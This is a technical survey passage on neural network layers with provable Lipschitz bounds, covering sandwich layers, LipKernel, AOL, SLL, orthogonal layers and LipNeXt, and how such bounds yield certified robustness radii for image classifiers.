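Algorithm 1 in Wang and Manchester's paper computes the output of a convolutional sandwich layer for an image with $s \times s$ pixels:

```
input:  h_in (p × s × s),  P ((p+q) × q × s × s),  d (q),  b (q)

1   H_in  = FFT(h_in)
2   Psi   = diag(exp(d));  A, B = Cayley(FFT(P))     at each frequency
3   H     = sqrt(2) * inverse(Psi) @ B @ H_in        at each frequency
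4   H     = FFT(activation(inverse_FFT(H) + b))
5   H_out = sqrt(2) * conj_transpose(A) @ Psi @ H    at each frequency
6   h_out = inverse_FFT(H_out)
```

`FFT` is the fast Fourier transform, applied to each channel separately. Line 1 transforms the input image.

Line 2 prepares the layer's matrices. The array $P$ holds the free parameters $X$ and $Y$, which are now kernels. In the paper's image classifiers the default kernel is 3 by 3, and the program fills the rest of the $s \times s$ grid with zeros before transforming it. The Cayley transform then gives a $q \times q$ matrix $A$ and a $q \times p$ matrix $B$ for each frequency. This line does not depend on the image, so the program can run it once for a whole batch.

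Line 3 applies the first half of the sandwich. The scaling $\Psi$ multiplies each channel by a single number, so applying it before or after the Fourier transform gives the same result.

Line 4 must transform back to pixels, add the bias, apply the activation and transform forward again, because the activation acts on each pixel separately and mixes frequencies. For example, the row $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ is a single wave, but a ReLU turns it into $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which is half the same wave plus a constant of one half. An operation that acts on each frequency separately could not produce this constant.

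Line 5 applies the second half, and line 6 returns the result to pixels. A sandwich layer thus needs two Fourier transforms of the image and two inverse transforms, while an orthogonal convolution needs only one of each because its activation comes at the end. If two adjacent sandwich layers work on images of the same size, line 6 of the first and line 1 of the second cancel, so a program could skip both.

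The dense layer's proof of the Lipschitz bound of 1 also applies to the convolutional layer. With suitable normalisation, the Fourier transform preserves length, so $AA^* + BB^* = I$ at every frequency implies the same equation for the huge matrices that represent the convolutions. Each pixel in each channel then counts as one hidden unit.

All the pixels in a channel share one entry of $\Psi$, and therefore one multiplier. In a network made only of unstrided circular convolutions, this sharing doesn't make the semidefinite condition harder to satisfy. If some choice of multipliers satisfies the condition, so does every shifted copy of it, and so does the average of all the copies, which is the same at every pixel.

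### Counting the inverses

An image with 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 frequencies. Because the pixels are real numbers, opposite frequencies have complex conjugate values, so an $s$ by $s$ image needs only $s \times (\lfloor s/2 \rfloor + 1)$ of them, which is $32 \times 17 = 544$ for $s = 32$. A layer with 64 output channels requires 544 complex inverses of size 64 by 64, or roughly $544 \cdot 64^3 \approx 143$ million complex multiplications. This is about two million times less work than inverting the full matrix, and a graphics processor can compute all 544 inverses in parallel.

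The running cost of a convolutional sandwich layer grows with the cube of the number of channels and the square of the image width, but the size of the trainable kernel has little effect on it. Classifiers usually shrink the image as they add channels, which keeps the total manageable. In the small network that Wang and Manchester used for 32-by-32 photographs, the dense layer after the convolutions has 4,096 inputs and 512 outputs. By a rough count, computing its matrices takes more than twice as many multiplications as computing those of all four convolutional layers together.

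Trockman and Kolter measured the overhead of orthogonal convolutions, which use the same per-frequency Cayley transform. ResNet9, a small residual network, took 43.9 seconds per pass through the training images with orthogonal convolutions and 14.6 seconds with ordinary circular convolutions. A wider residual network took 210.6 seconds with orthogonal convolutions and 48.4 seconds with circular ones.

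### Padding, stride and image size

Circular padding treats the left and right edges of a photograph as neighbours. Trockman and Kolter expected this to do little harm when the subject is near the centre. Most convolutional networks instead pad the image with zeros. This breaks the circular structure, so the Fourier transform no longer separates the frequencies.

Switching to zero padding after training can invalidate the Lipschitz bound. For example, replacing the wrap-around with zeros raises the spectral norm of the four-pixel kernel $(0.2, 0.4, 0.8, -0.4)$ from 1 to about 1.05. Delattre and colleagues derive a correction factor that turns an estimate for circular padding into a valid bound for zero padding, but it requires a kernel smaller than the image, and the kernels of $A$ and $B$ usually fill the image.

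A convolution with stride 2 computes only every second output in each direction. It discards information and has no inverse, so Trockman and Kolter imitate it by rearranging each 2-by-2 block of pixels into one pixel with four times as many channels. Wang and Manchester use the same rearrangement, which leaves all distances unchanged. A 32-by-32 image with 64 channels becomes a 16-by-16 image with 256 channels, and a sandwich layer that reduces the 256 channels to 64 needs only $16 \times 9 = 144$ inverses.

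The original sandwich networks contain no pooling. A designer could insert a pooling layer with a known Lipschitz bound between two sandwich layers, but the network's bound would then again be a product of separate bounds. Pauli and colleagues note that the published code accepts only images whose width is a power of two. The Fourier method itself works for any width.

After training, there are two ways to run the layer. One is to transform $A$ and $B$ back into pixel kernels, but these are as large as the image. Applying one 32-by-32 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels takes 4.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 38 million for a 3-by-3 kernel. The other way is to keep the Fourier form and perform the transforms for every image.

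### Convolutions with a memory

A different description of convolutions avoids the Fourier transform. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer had used it to bound the Lipschitz constants of trained networks for one-dimensional signals, such as sound or heartbeats. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, then built a direct parameterization on it. The convolution becomes a system that reads the signal one step at a time and remembers the last few inputs. If $u_i$ is the input at step $i$ and $m_i$ is the memory, the layer computes

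$$m_{i+1} = S m_i + E u_i, \qquad v_i = C m_i + D u_i + b .$$

The matrices $S$ and $E$ contain only zeros and ones. They move the newest input into the memory and drop the oldest. All the kernel weights are in $C$ and $D$.

A kernel with two weights shows how this leads to a Lipschitz bound. Let $v_i = 0.6\,u_i + 0.4\,u_{i-1}$, so that the memory holds just the previous input. Since squaring is a convex function,

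$$(\Delta v_i)^2 \le 0.6\,(\Delta u_i)^2 + 0.4\,(\Delta u_{i-1})^2 .$$

Each input's squared change contributes 60% of its value to the current step and 40% to the next. Summing over the steps gives $\sum (\Delta v_i)^2 \le \sum (\Delta u_i)^2$, so the convolution has a Lipschitz bound of 1. This argument works for signals of any length. The memory starts at zero, which is equivalent to zero padding.

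In general, a positive definite matrix $Q$ determines how much of each change the memory carries forward. In the example $Q$ is 0.4. Pauli and colleagues compute a valid $Q$ from a free matrix $G$:

$$Q^{-1} = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} S^j \left( E X_-^{-1} E^\top + G^\top G + \epsilon I \right) (S^\top)^j .$$

Control engineers call this sum a controllability Gramian. It stops after $r$ terms because the memory holds only $r$ past inputs. The matrix $X_-$ comes from the previous layer and specifies how strongly to count changes in each direction when measuring their size. The kernel then has almost the same formula as the weights of a dense LBDN:

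$$[\,C \ \ D\,] = \sqrt2\, \Psi^{-1} B\, L_F .$$

$B$ again comes from the Cayley transform. The last factor is now $L_F$, a square root of a matrix built from $Q$ and $X_-$, whereas in the dense formula it is the second half of the previous sandwich layer, $\sqrt2\, A_{k-1}^\top \Psi_{k-1}$. Both $B$ and $L_F$ become part of the kernel, so they add no computation after training.

In a test on electrocardiograms, networks sorted 13,245 test heartbeats into five types. An unconstrained network reached 94.9% accuracy, with a proven Lipschitz bound of 147. A network trained with $\gamma = 50$ reached 94.7%, with a proven bound of 45.3. Accuracy fell to 90.0% for $\gamma = 10$ and 84.8% for $\gamma = 5$. A network trained with a penalty on large weights instead had a similar proven bound, 45.7, but reached only 92.4%. For the three constrained networks, the largest sensitivities found by search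 were only 33% to 44% of the proven bounds, so these bounds may be quite loose.

### LipKernel

LipKernel extends this approach to images using the Roesser model, which has one memory for each direction. One stores the pixels already read along a row, and the other carries partial sums from row to row. Each memory needs its own matrix like $Q$. No general formula for such a pair exists, but the row memory does not depend on the other one, so Pauli and colleagues can compute its matrix first, then use it to compute the second.

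For a 3-by-3 kernel, the weights for two of the three rows are free parameters, and a formula based on the Cayley transform gives the third. If the free rows are large, the formula lowers the matrix $X$ passed to the next layer, which then gets a smaller kernel. Like the LBDN, LipKernel therefore allows one layer to amplify changes if later layers compensate. However, one step of the construction uses a stronger condition than necessary, so LipKernel can exclude some kernels that would satisfy the bound.

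The kernel size and the number of channels determine the size of the largest matrices. With 64 channels and a 3-by-3 kernel, each memory has 128 entries regardless of image size. The method also handles true strides, zero padding, and average and maximum pooling. After training, the result is an ordinary convolution that any standard library can run.

Pauli and colleagues timed LipKernel, sandwich and orthogonal layers on a laptop with different numbers of channels, image sizes and kernel sizes, averaging over ten random initialisations. LipKernel layers took from less than 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. The sandwich and orthogonal layers, which are Fourier-based, were 100 to 1,000 times slower, taking from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. For a robot, a difference of this size could mean reacting once every ten seconds instead of 100 times per second.

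Part of this gap may be avoidable. Pauli and colleagues include matrix inverses in the computation needed to run a sandwich layer in Fourier form, but a program can compute $A$ and $B$ for each frequency once after training and store them, as with the dense layer. Applying them to a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels takes about 18 million real multiplications plus the Fourier transforms, no more than an ordinary 3-by-3 convolution. However, the stored matrices take much more memory, with about 4.5 million complex numbers instead of the convolution's 36,864 weights.

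Another experiment compared accuracy on MNIST digits enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. Each network had two convolutional and two dense layers with ReLU activations, and was trained for 20 epochs from three different initialisations. There were two designs, one that shrinks the image with strides and one that uses average pooling. The sandwich and orthogonal layers appear only in the strided design. AOL, which rescales weights to keep each layer's norm at most 1, does not support strides and appears only in the pooling design.

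In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its bound rules out any successful attack of size 108/255, or about 0.42. The last column gives the accuracy after an actual attack of size 1 that follows the gradient of the loss.

| Design | $\gamma$ | Method | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
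| Strides | 1 | Orthogonal | 94.6% | 88.3% | 83.7% |
| | | Sandwich | 97.3% | 93.8% | 90.5% |
| | | LipKernel | 96.6% | 92.6% | 88.3% |
| Strides | 2 | Orthogonal | 97.7% | 91.8% | 89.1% |
| | | Sandwich | 98.9% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| | | LipKernel | 98.2% | 93.6% | 89.8% |
| Strides | 4 | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| | | Sandwich | 99.3% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| | | LipKernel | 98.9% | 91.3% | 88.6% |
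| Pooling | 1 | AOL | 88.7% | 77.2% | 70.6% |
| | | LipKernel | 91.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Pooling | 2 | AOL | 93.0% | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| | | LipKernel | 94.9% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| Pooling | 4 | AOL | 95.9% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| | | LipKernel | 97.1% | 75.7% | 80.0% |

In the strided design, the sandwich layer is best on every measure, though its test accuracy is at most 0.7 percentage points higher than LipKernel's. LipKernel beats the orthogonal layer for $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, but is weaker under attack at $\gamma = 4$. LipKernel's test accuracy is always higher than AOL's, but its certified accuracy at this attack size is lower for two of the three bounds.

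LipKernel supports pooling, but its pooling networks were less accurate here than its strided ones at every $\gamma$ (91.7% against 96.6% at $\gamma = 1$). Handwritten digits are an easy test, on which the unconstrained networks scored at least 99%. On this evidence, LipKernel is slightly less accurate than the sandwich layer but runs as an ordinary convolution.

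## Other ways to build layers with a Lipschitz bound of 1

The simplest alternatives to the sandwich layer keep the spectral norm of each weight matrix $W$ at or below 1, which gives every layer $\sigma(Wx + b)$ a Lipschitz bound of 1. These methods differ in how they turn an unconstrained matrix $V$ into such a $W$. Residual layers, which add a correction to their input, instead constrain the weights and the activation together, as the sandwich layer does.

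### Rescaling the weights

Spectral normalisation sets $W = V/\|V\|$. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) made this fast enough to do at every training step. Its method estimates $\|V\|$ by multiplying a vector by $V^\top$ and then by $V$, and reuses the resulting vector at the next step. The weights change little between steps, so one round per step keeps the estimate close. For convolutions, *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) replaces the two multiplications with the convolution and its transpose, which avoids building the full matrix.

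This estimate has the form $u^\top V v$ for unit vectors $u$ and $v$, so it cannot exceed $\|V\|$. If the estimate is slightly too low, $W$ has a norm slightly above 1. A strict guarantee therefore requires calculating the norms more carefully after training.

Dividing by a single number also shrinks every direction equally. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3, \tfrac13)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1, \tfrac19)$, which almost erases the second coordinate. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid this by giving each column its own scale. Their almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) uses

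$$W = V T^{-1/2}, \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j |V^\top V|_{ij} ,$$

where $T$ is diagonal. For $V = \mathrm{diag}(3, \tfrac13)$, this gives the identity matrix.

Each diagonal entry of $T - V^\top V$ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalue by Gershgorin's circle theorem. This property, written $V^\top V \preceq T$, implies $W^\top W \preceq I$, and therefore $\|W\| \le 1$.

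AOL takes little compute because using absolute values avoids both iteration and matrix inversion, but it also removes any cancellation between positive and negative entries. For example, if $V$ has three columns of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 120° to one another, every row of $|V^\top V|$ sums to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2$, so AOL divides $V$ by $\sqrt2$. The norm of $V$ is only $\sqrt{1.5}$, so $W$ has norm 0.87, below the allowed 1.

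If the columns of $V$ are orthogonal, nothing cancels and AOL scales each column to length 1. Prach and Lampert found that training makes the columns nearly orthogonal. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) partly explain this in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* by showing that, among all diagonal scalings that pass the row-sum test, AOL's scaling brings $W^\top W$ closest to the identity.

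### Orthogonal layers

Orthogonal layers require every singular value of $W$ to be 1, so $\|Wx\| = \|x\|$ for every $x$. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by $W^\top$, which also preserves their length. ReLU can still shorten them, but MaxMin does not. Orthogonal layers, spectral normalisation and AOL can all use MaxMin because their proofs only require that the activation never enlarge a distance. In a sandwich layer, MaxMin can break the bound.

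Two constructions start from the skew-symmetric matrix $S = V - V^\top$. Trockman and Kolter use the Cayley transform $(I - S)(I + S)^{-1}$, which is the LBDN's version with $Y = 0$. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), from *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), uses the matrix exponential:

$$W = \exp(S) = I + S + \tfrac{1}{2!} S^2 + \tfrac{1}{3!} S^3 + \cdots$$

The transpose of $\exp(S)$ is $\exp(-S)$, which is also its inverse, so $W$ is orthogonal.

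*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre et al., 2021) derives both the exponential and the Cayley transform from the differential equation $\dot x = Sx$, which moves a point without changing its distance from the origin. The exponential solves the equation exactly, and the Cayley transform is the midpoint approximation. In two dimensions, with off-diagonal entries $\pm t$ in $S$, the exponential rotates a vector by $t$ radians, while the Cayley transform rotates it by $2\arctan t$, which is always less than half a turn.

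SOC computes convolutions without the Fourier transform by applying a skew-symmetric kernel to the image repeatedly and adding up the terms of the series. According to Araujo and colleagues, this takes 6 to 12 convolutions per layer. Stopping the series early leaves a small error. For a rotation by one radian, the terms up to $S^5$ lengthen vectors by 0.09%, so the layer slightly exceeds its bound of 1.

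*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows how to compute a single final kernel for SOC after training, by repeatedly convolving the original kernel with itself and adding up the results, although Brau and colleagues state that SOC cannot store one. With a 3-by-3 kernel and powers up to the sixth, the combined kernel is 13 by 13. It needs 169 multiplications per pixel for each pair of channels, while six 3-by-3 convolutions need 54. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library for such layers, reports that the gain is limited in practice because convolution software is optimised for small kernels.

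The block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO) needs no series. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, start from a free matrix $V$ with $m$ rows and $n < m$ linearly independent columns and set

$$W = I - 2P, \qquad P = V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top .$$

$P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$, so $P^\top = P$ and $P^2 = P$. Hence $W^\top W = I - 4P + 4P^2 = I$. The layer reverses the part of the input that lies in this space and leaves the rest unchanged. When $V$ has a single column, the layer is a mirror reflection.

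BRO inverts only an $n \times n$ matrix, while the Cayley transform inverts an $m \times m$ one. But $W$ is always symmetric, with eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$, so one BRO layer cannot produce most rotations. If $V$ were square, $W$ would always be $-I$. LOT, an older method, can produce any orthogonal matrix from $(VV^\top)^{-1/2}V$. It finds the inverse square root by Newton's method, but Lai and colleagues report that this iteration can lose orthogonality for some starting weights, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

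BRO convolutions use the Fourier transform and apply one small matrix at each frequency. To stop opposite edges of the image from mixing, Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros before the convolution and crop the border afterwards. Padding doesn't change distances and cropping can't increase them, so the bound of 1 still holds, although the layer no longer preserves length exactly.

### Residual layers

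A residual layer computes $x + F(x)$, so the input has a direct path to the output. If all we know is that $F$ has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum may have constant 2. Meunier and colleagues avoid this with a correction that always works against the input. Their convex potential layer (CPL) is

$$h(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|V\|^2}\, V \sigma(V^\top x + b) .$$

The term $V\sigma(V^\top x + b)$ is the gradient of a convex function, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Such a step does not move two points farther apart unless the step size is too large. The largest step size that is guaranteed not to move them apart here is $2/\|V\|^2$, which CPL uses.

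We can also check the bound with the diagonal matrix $J$ of slopes from the sandwich layer's proof. The difference between two runs satisfies

$$\Delta h = \Big( I - \tfrac{2}{\|V\|^2} V J V^\top \Big) \Delta x .$$

The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $VJV^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|V\|^2$, so the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets lie between $-1$ and 1. With one input, one ReLU unit, $V = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$.

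CPL gives every hidden unit the same step size. Araujo and colleagues give each unit its own in the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming:

$$h(x) = x - 2 V T^{-1} \sigma(V^\top x + b), \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j |V^\top V|_{ij} \frac{q_j}{q_i} .$$

The numbers $q_i$ are positive and trainable. If they are all equal, $T$ is the same as in AOL. Raising one $q_i$ allows a longer step for that unit but requires shorter steps for units whose weights overlap with its weights. For any choice of $q$, Gershgorin's theorem gives $V^\top V \preceq T$, so the eigenvalue argument for CPL also works for SLL.

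The first published code for SLL violated the bound. To avoid division by zero, it added $10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ in the denominator, which can make $T$ too small. For one ReLU unit with $V = 1$, $b = 0$ and $q = 10^{-6}$, $T$ is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, and the layer computes $x - 4\max(0, x)$, which has slope $-3$ for positive inputs. After Kai Hu, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reported the problem, Araujo and colleagues published a correction in October 2023. One of their remedies replaces $q_i$ with $e^{q_i}$, which cannot be zero.

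The condition $V^\top V \preceq T$ covers all these methods, as Araujo and colleagues point out. Any positive diagonal $T$ that satisfies it gives both a linear layer and a residual layer with a bound of 1:

| Method | Diagonal matrix $T$ | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\lVert V\rVert^2 I$ | $VT^{-1/2}x + b$ |
| Orthogonal | $I$, with $V^\top V = I$ | $VT^{-1/2}x + b$ |
| AOL | row sums of $\lvert V^\top V\rvert$ | $VT^{-1/2}x + b$ |
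| CPL | $\lVert V\rVert^2 I$ | $x - 2VT^{-1}\sigma(V^\top x + b)$ |
| SLL | row sums weighted by $q_j/q_i$ | $x - 2VT^{-1}\sigma(V^\top x + b)$ |

The table also leads to new layers. For example, an orthogonal $V$ gives the residual layer $x - 2V\sigma(V^\top x + b)$. With ReLU, its Jacobian is $I - 2VJV^\top$, where $J$ selects the active units. This is a block reflector built from the selected columns of $V$, so the layer preserves the length of gradients for every input.

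### One inequality for SLL and the sandwich layer

Both SLL and the sandwich layer have the form

$$h(x) = Kx + G\sigma(V^\top x + b) ,$$

where $K$ is the skip connection. Repeating the derivation of the semidefinite condition for this layer shows that $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound if some positive diagonal $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} \gamma I - \tfrac1\gamma K^\top K & -\tfrac1\gamma K^\top G - V\Lambda \\ -\tfrac1\gamma G^\top K - \Lambda V^\top & 2\Lambda - \tfrac1\gamma G^\top G \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

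Araujo and colleagues prove this for $\gamma = 1$. Wang and Manchester give a version for general $\gamma$ that omits the factor $\tfrac1\gamma$ from the blocks containing $K$. The omission makes no difference when $\gamma = 1$ or $K = 0$.

The first case is an identity skip connection, $K = I$, with $\gamma = 1$. The top-left block is then zero. A matrix without negative eigenvalues can have a zero block on its diagonal only if the rest of that row is also zero, so $G = -V\Lambda$. The remaining condition is $2\Lambda - \Lambda V^\top V \Lambda \succeq 0$. Substituting $T = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ gives $V^\top V \preceq T$ and $G = -2VT^{-1}$, which is SLL. The outgoing weights are therefore a rescaled, negated copy of the incoming ones.

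With no skip connection, $K = 0$, eliminating the top-left block for $\gamma = 1$ leaves

$$2\Lambda - G^\top G - \Lambda V^\top V \Lambda \succeq 0 .$$

The sandwich layer has $V^\top = \sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B$, $G = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi$ and $\Lambda = \Psi^2$, which makes the left-hand side zero. Its incoming and outgoing weights can point in unrelated directions, but making one set larger reduces how large the other can be.

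For bounds other than 1, we can multiply the input of an SLL layer by $\gamma^q$ and its output by $\gamma^p$, with $p + q = 1$. Wang and Manchester's Example 4.1 shows that this misses some residual layers that satisfy the inequality:

$$h_1(x) = x_1 + \sigma(b_1), \qquad h_2(x) = x_2 + 0.001\, \sigma(x_2 + b_2) .$$

In the notation above, $K = I$, $V = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ and $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.001)$. The first hidden unit only adds a constant to the first output, which therefore has slope 1. The slope of the second output lies between 1 and 1.001. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 1.001, and the inequality holds for this bound with $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(251, 0.001)$.

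A rescaled SLL layer cannot have these weights. The top-left entry is 1 in $G$ but 0 in $V$, so no diagonal $T$ gives $G = -2VT^{-1}$. The second unit cannot be an SLL unit either, because it adds to the skip connection and an SLL unit always subtracts from it. This is possible because the top-left block is no longer zero when $\gamma > 1$, so $G$ need not be a multiple of $-V\Lambda$.

The example concerns the weights more than the function. With ReLU, a rescaled SLL layer with three hidden units can compute the same function up to a constant if $T$ may be any diagonal matrix with $V^\top V \preceq T$. Let the columns of $V$ be $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and let $T = 2002\,I$. Multiplying the output by 1.001 turns the skip connection into $1.001x$. The first two units together subtract $0.001x_1$ everywhere, and the third reduces the slope of the second output from 1.001 to 1 where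 the function in the example has slope 1.

### What the constraints allow

An LBDN can represent every feed-forward network whose weight matrices have norm at most 1, as long as its activation is slope-restricted. To prove this, set $\gamma = 1$ and $\Lambda = I$ in the semidefinite condition for the whole network. The matrix then splits into a sum with one term per weight matrix, each of the form

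$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -W_k^\top \\ -W_k & I \end{bmatrix} ,$$

and such a term has no negative eigenvalue exactly when $\|W_k\| \le 1$. The network passes the test, so by Theorem 3.1 the LBDN formula can produce its weights.

The converse fails, because the two-unit network for $|x|$ has a bound of 1 although both its weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$. Spectral normalisation, AOL and orthogonal layers all exclude these weights because they limit each matrix separately. A sandwich layer ends halfway through a weight matrix, so neighbouring layers can compensate for each other. However, networks with norm-1 matrices can use MaxMin, so they include some networks that no LBDN can represent.

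SLL's bound also accounts for the activation and both sets of weights together, but only within one layer. The bound for a stack of SLL layers is the product of the layers' separate bounds, so one layer cannot amplify a difference even if the next would reduce it. SLL's advantage is its skip connection, which lets a layer compute the identity function with a bound of 1 when its correction is zero, whereas an LBDN with one hidden layer of ReLUs needs $\gamma \ge 2$ to compute $x$ on the whole line.

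The skip connection also helps gradients in deep networks, because any direction the active units do not affect passes through unchanged. This guarantee is weaker than an orthogonal layer's, since a unit with the right step size can cancel its direction completely. A sandwich layer has no direct path for gradients, so they can shrink in very deep networks.

### Residual blocks with several inner layers

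CPL and SLL have one hidden layer inside each residual block, while ordinary residual networks often have two or more. In their $LDL^\top$ construction of December 2025, Juston and colleagues apply the semidefinite condition to a block with $n$ inner layers:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_j = \sigma(C_j z_{j-1} + b_j), \qquad y = Kx + G z_n .$$

They factorise the condition's matrix as $LDL^\top$ and work out the diagonal blocks of $D$ in order:

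$$D_1 = \gamma^2 I - K^\top K, \qquad D_{j+1} = 2\Lambda_j - \Lambda_j C_j D_j^{-1} C_j^\top \Lambda_j \ \text{ for } j < n .$$

The last block also contains $G$. All these blocks must have positive eigenvalues. The first requires $\|K\| < \gamma$, and each later block limits $C_j$ by an amount that depends on the earlier layers.

To satisfy the limits, Juston and colleagues start from free matrices $V_j$ and compute

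$$U_j = V_j (\alpha I + V_j^\top V_j)^{-1/2} , \qquad C_j = \sqrt2\, U_j D_j^{1/2} ,$$

with $\alpha > 0$. A singular value $s$ of $V_j$ becomes $s/\sqrt{\alpha + s^2}$ in $U_j$, which is always below 1. Similar formulas give $K$ and $G$. Replacing the symmetric square roots with triangular Cholesky factors cuts the cost of each from about $\tfrac83 n^3$ to $\tfrac13 n^3$ operations for an $n \times n$ matrix.

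These formulas fix every $\Lambda_j$ at $I$, so they exclude more than borderline weights, contrary to Juston and colleagues' claim. For example, with no skip connection and $\gamma = 1$, they cannot produce the weights $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$, which need $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14, 4)$. ReLU networks lose no functions this way, because we can rescale their hidden units until $\Lambda = I$ works, but we cannot rescale the hidden units of tanh networks like this.

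An identity skip connection with a bound of 1 is a borderline case, where $D_1$ is zero and has no inverse. With two or more inner layers, the condition then requires both $C_1$ and $G$ to be zero, so the block can only compute the identity function. SLL avoids this because its outgoing weights mirror its incoming ones, but a deeper branch lacks this symmetry. The $LDL^\top$ construction therefore has to use a trainable skip matrix with norm below $\gamma$. In Juston and colleagues' own tests, sandwich layers still had the highest certified accuracy.

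### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrices directly, which avoids the computation needed to convert free parameters into weights. Its first author, Kai Hu, found the error in the SLL code.

Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface. The two-dimensional rotations, for example, form a circle. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line and leaves the surface. If $X$ is an orthogonal weight matrix and $\nabla$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, LipNeXt's basic update is

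$$S = \tfrac12 \left( X^\top \nabla - \nabla^\top X \right), \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(-\eta S) ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Taking the skew-symmetric part of $X^\top\nabla$ removes the component of the gradient that points off the surface. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so $X_{\text{new}}$ is too. SOC uses the same fact to build a whole weight matrix, but here the exponential only has to describe one small step.

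The exponential takes less computation when the steps are small. If the Frobenius norm of the exponent $E$ is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential with $I + E + \tfrac12 E^2$. For larger steps they add terms up to the third or fourth power, and they compute the full exponential only if the norm reaches 1. With the shortest formula, each step can stretch a vector by at most about 0.00002%. This could add up to 0.2% over 10,000 steps, so at the end of each pass through the data they replace $X$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which they find by computing the singular value decomposition of $X$ and setting every singular value to 1.

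LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that stabilises training by periodically averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For instance, averaging a rotation by 0° with one by 180° gives the zero matrix. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the updates made since the earlier weights, halves the sum and applies it to those weights as a single step. The paper's pseudocode omits the skew-symmetric projection needed to keep the updates orthogonal, but its equations include it.

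This optimiser handles square matrices, not convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update that acts directly on a kernel and keeps the convolution's bound at 1. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring pixels with a spatial shift, which has no trainable weights. It moves groups of channels, each a sixteenth or an eighth of the total, one pixel left, right, up or down and leaves the remaining channels in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges them and preserves length.

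Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a convolution on one channel preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. The kernel of a length-preserving convolution must be perpendicular to its shifted copies. For the kernel $(a, b)$, shifting by one pixel gives the inner product $ab$, so $a$ or $b$ must be zero. The theorem holds only if the kernel is small compared with the image, a condition its statement omits. For example, the kernel $(0.2, 0.4, 0.8, -0.4)$ preserves length on a circular row of four pixels, although all its weights are non-zero.

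A LipNeXt block surrounds the shift with trainable orthogonal matrices $R$ and $M$, which act on the channels of each pixel:

$$Y = R^\top\, \mathrm{shift}\big( R(X + p) \big), \qquad Z = \sigma(MY + b) .$$

$X$ is now the image, and $p$ is a trainable constant for each pixel that encodes the pixel's position. Without $R$, the same channels would move in every block. The formula for $Y$ describes an orthogonal convolution with a cross-shaped kernel covering a pixel and its four neighbours, although Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free.

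The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, so it preserves the length of gradients. If it acts on half the channels, adding suitable rotations before and after it gives MaxMin. A sandwich layer could not use this activation, because the activation's slope can be $-1$.

The optimiser adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, and Hu and colleagues used it to train networks with up to two billion parameters. LipNeXt still bounds each layer separately, so neighbouring layers cannot compensate for each other as they can in an LBDN, but its networks can be much larger.

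## How a Lipschitz bound becomes a guarantee against attacks

How large an attack a classifier can provably withstand at a given input depends on its Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ and its margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest.

### The certified radius

Let $f$ be a network with Lipschitz bound $\gamma$, let $c$ be the class it predicts for an input $x$, and let $j$ be any other class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by a vector $\Delta f$ of length at most $\gamma\|\delta\|$. The gap between the two scores changes by $\Delta f_c - \Delta f_j$, which is the inner product of $\Delta f$ with a vector that has a 1 in position $c$, a $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so

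$$|\Delta f_c - \Delta f_j| \le \sqrt2\, \|\Delta f\| \le \sqrt2\, \gamma\, \|\delta\| .$$

The difference of two scores therefore has the Lipschitz bound $\sqrt2\,\gamma$. Every such gap starts at the margin $M$ or above, so no other class can overtake $c$ while $\sqrt2\,\gamma\|\delta\| < M$. The certified radius is

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\, \gamma} .$$

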